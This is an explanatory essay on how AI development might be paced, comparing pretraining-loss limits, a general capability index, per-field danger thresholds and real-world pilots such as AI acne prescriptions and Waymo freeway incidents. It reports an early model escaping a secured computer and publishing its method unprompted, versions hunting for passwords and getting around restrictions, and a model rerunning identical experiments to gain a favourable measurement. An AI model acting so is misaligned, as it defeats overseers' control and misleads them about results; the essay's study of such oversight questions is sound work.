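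That point may be close. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models and found that loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. GPT-4.5, released in 2025, had a loss of about 0.876. Getting from there to 0.70 would take eight years at the old rate and just over one at the new rate.

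Kaplan supports shared measures but objects to relying on loss, because it misses everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) sets out Kaplan's comparison with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), the company's own version of Epoch AI's index:

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
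| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |

A loss limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had nearly the same loss while their AECI rose from 130 to 140. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) explains how a limit on loss alone could make matters worse. Companies would have a reason to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which has alignment problems of its own. They could also use the waiting time to find better training methods.

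Loss per token is also hard to compare across companies. Anthropic's models split each word into more tokens, which lowers the loss per token (Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 90. If one divides the passage into 100 tokens and the other into 130, their losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69, and only the second appears to have reached Pachocki's danger zone. Dividing by the number of characters would solve this problem, but the companies would also have to use the same text. OpenAI and Anthropic each measured their models on their own code, so outsiders can compare only how fast each company's loss is falling.

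A company could also cheat a limit on loss. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) note in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* that a model could be extremely capable without using the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly, so it would comply with the limit. They still think a temporary limit on loss would be good, though less good than other ways to slow development.

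Loss on a company's code does not directly measure vision or robot control. Using it as a trigger assumes that those abilities follow from language and code, or that they matter less for safety. There is some evidence for the first assumption in visual reasoning, but little in perception or fine movement.

### A general score and Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of partners in 2026. In the model's system card (a long report on its tests), the company used a general capability score, the AECI, to check whether AI was speeding up its own development. The AECI draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns AI that doubles the pace of progress.

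The researchers plotted the score of each Anthropic model that had set a new high. For each of three dates, corresponding to the three models before Mythos Preview, they drew one straight line through the earlier models and another through the later ones, then divided the second slope by the first. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. The lowest ratio comes from the split at Claude Opus 4.5, where *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that the slope rose from 15.5 points a year to 28.8.

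A single model can produce that much variation. Suppose scores had been rising by 15 points a year, and the newest model scores 8 points above that trend. If the later line covers one year, its slope is 15 + 8, or 23 points a year, and the ratio is about 1.5. If it covers only three months, the same 8 points add 32 to the yearly slope, and the ratio is about 3.1.

Mythos Preview's score was also uncertain, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure the model precisely. Anthropic reports that a different reasonable choice of benchmarks could have made the model look more or less exceptional. Claude Opus 4.7, a later and less capable model, was back on the old trend. This is some evidence against a lasting change in Anthropic's pace, but not against faster progress in its most capable models.

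Because 1.86 is below 2 and 4.3 is above it, the outcome of a rule based on the ratio alone would have depended on the choice of date. Anthropic's rule also requires AI to be the cause of the acceleration, and the company concluded that AI was not the cause. Staff who had made the main advances said in interviews that they had received little help from AI. Anthropic calls this its most direct evidence and also the evidence it can least substantiate in public. Staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, but the company calculated that this would less than double the pace of overall progress, because researchers also need compute to test their ideas. Doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

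These reasons are plausible, but they all come from Anthropic, which stood to lose from a different answer. Anthropic also notes that the slope measures only past progress. It reflects any help earlier models gave in building Mythos Preview, while the risk depends on how much Mythos Preview helps to build its successors.

Any general score is harder to rely on when a system's abilities are uneven. If a system improved sharply only in cybersecurity, an index with few cybersecurity tests would barely rise, just as the ECI barely rises when vision improves. A developer's system could therefore reach a dangerous level of capability in one field while its index score stayed on trend.

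### Separate thresholds for biology, cyber and AI research

Many developers have therefore written safety frameworks that treat dangerous fields separately. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, a developer names in advance the abilities that would create an intolerable risk without enough safeguards. One example is helping people with basic technical training to make and use biological weapons. To test for this ability, researchers can ask novices to carry out a harmless simulation of the key steps, some with the model and some without, and compare how many in each group succeed.

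The consequences of a capability measurement depend on the framework. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reached "High" in any of these areas needed adequate safeguards before release, and one that reached "Critical" also needed them during development. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy makes similar distinctions. In the May 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic (2026) assessed chemical and biological weapons, automated AI research, and serious misalignment under the policy, and reported cybersecurity tests in a separate section. It judged catastrophic risk to be low partly because Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview.

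Mythos Preview's results varied widely between fields. In biology, it made protocols for work with viruses more reliable, but they still averaged 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for Claude Opus 4.6, according to notes on the system card *Claude Mythos Preview*. In cybersecurity, it solved all 35 challenges from the Cybench benchmark on every attempt. It also completed a simulated attack on a company network that would take an expert more than ten hours, but failed on a simulation of industrial control systems.

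Anthropic based its decision about how to release the model on the cybersecurity results. People could still dispute whether the general score showed anything unusual, but the model could find unknown flaws in real programs and often write working attacks that exploited them. Anthropic therefore limited access to partners who would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own software. This is the clearest case so far of results in one field determining how quickly a general model was released.

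Tests of AI research were less useful for Mythos Preview because it passed every test threshold set at four or eight hours of expert work, and two of the three set at 40 hours. The tests could no longer rule out that it could replace researchers, though passing them did not prove that it could. Anthropic relied instead on its employees' daily experience with the model, including failures like the ones Owen and Bye found in later models. In one optimisation task, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments, most of which repeated identical code to get a favourable measurement by chance. Anthropic concluded that the model was below the threshold in its pacing rules, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

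Outsiders struggle to check such a judgment. In November 2026, METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic proposes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that companies regularly publish how much of their research AI performs, how well people oversee its actions and how they divide their compute. These figures track the danger of self-accelerating AI more closely than any benchmark does, but they too depend on outside evaluators having access.

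Domain tests can also miss dangers that appear only under conditions the testers did not reproduce. When a tester asked an early version of Mythos Preview to escape from a secured computer and contact a researcher, it did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked. Other early versions searched for passwords and tried to get around restrictions. Anthropic admits that it did not know how serious such risks were when it first let its staff use the model, because its automated tests could not imitate long sessions on networked computers. Separate thresholds may also miss combined risks, since a model slightly below the thresholds for both biology and cybersecurity could be more dangerous than one slightly above only one of them.

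Kaplan proposes using several measures together: general capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. A rule that slows development when any of them crosses a threshold would catch more systems with uneven capabilities, but would also produce more false alarms. If three independent measures each had a 10% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm would be about 27%.

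### Prescriptions in Utah and freeways in California

For systems with a narrow job, regulators can use evidence from the job itself. On 5 October 2026 Utah began a pilot in which an AI from the company Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit. Becker's Hospital Review's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (October 2026) describes how supervision loosens as the number of patients grows:

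| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| 1 to 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| 101 to 500 | Reviews every decision afterwards |
| After 500 | Checks a weekly sample |

Errors among the first 100 patients should do little harm, because a physician can catch them in time. If none of those patients has a serious error, the true rate is probably below 3% (with 95% confidence), and 500 patients without one would lower that limit to 0.6%. Rarer errors could easily go unnoticed. An AI that made a dangerous mistake once in 1,000 patients would have a 61% chance of making none among the first 500.

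That may be acceptable for acne, especially as the AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments. The same schedule would be much too fast for a drug that could kill one patient in 1,000. The right number of patients for each stage therefore depends on how much harm an error could do. A higher score on a general medical exam would not show how often this system makes mistakes with these patients.

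Waymo's driverless cars have a far longer record, with 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers in the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. Yet on 11 November California barred them from freeways after several entered a stretch closed for construction and one tried to drive around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (November 2026) reports that Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

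Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in these incidents, so they would not have raised its injury crash rate, and a regulator using that rate as its only trigger would have had no reason to act. The cars were very good at avoiding crashes on average but unreliable in an unusual situation that most human drivers understand. General scores are a poor trigger for language models because their abilities are uneven in the same way. California could respond narrowly because freeways are easy to separate from other roads. Withdrawing a general model from one dangerous use is much harder, because a model that can find flaws in a program for its owner to repair can also find them for an attacker.
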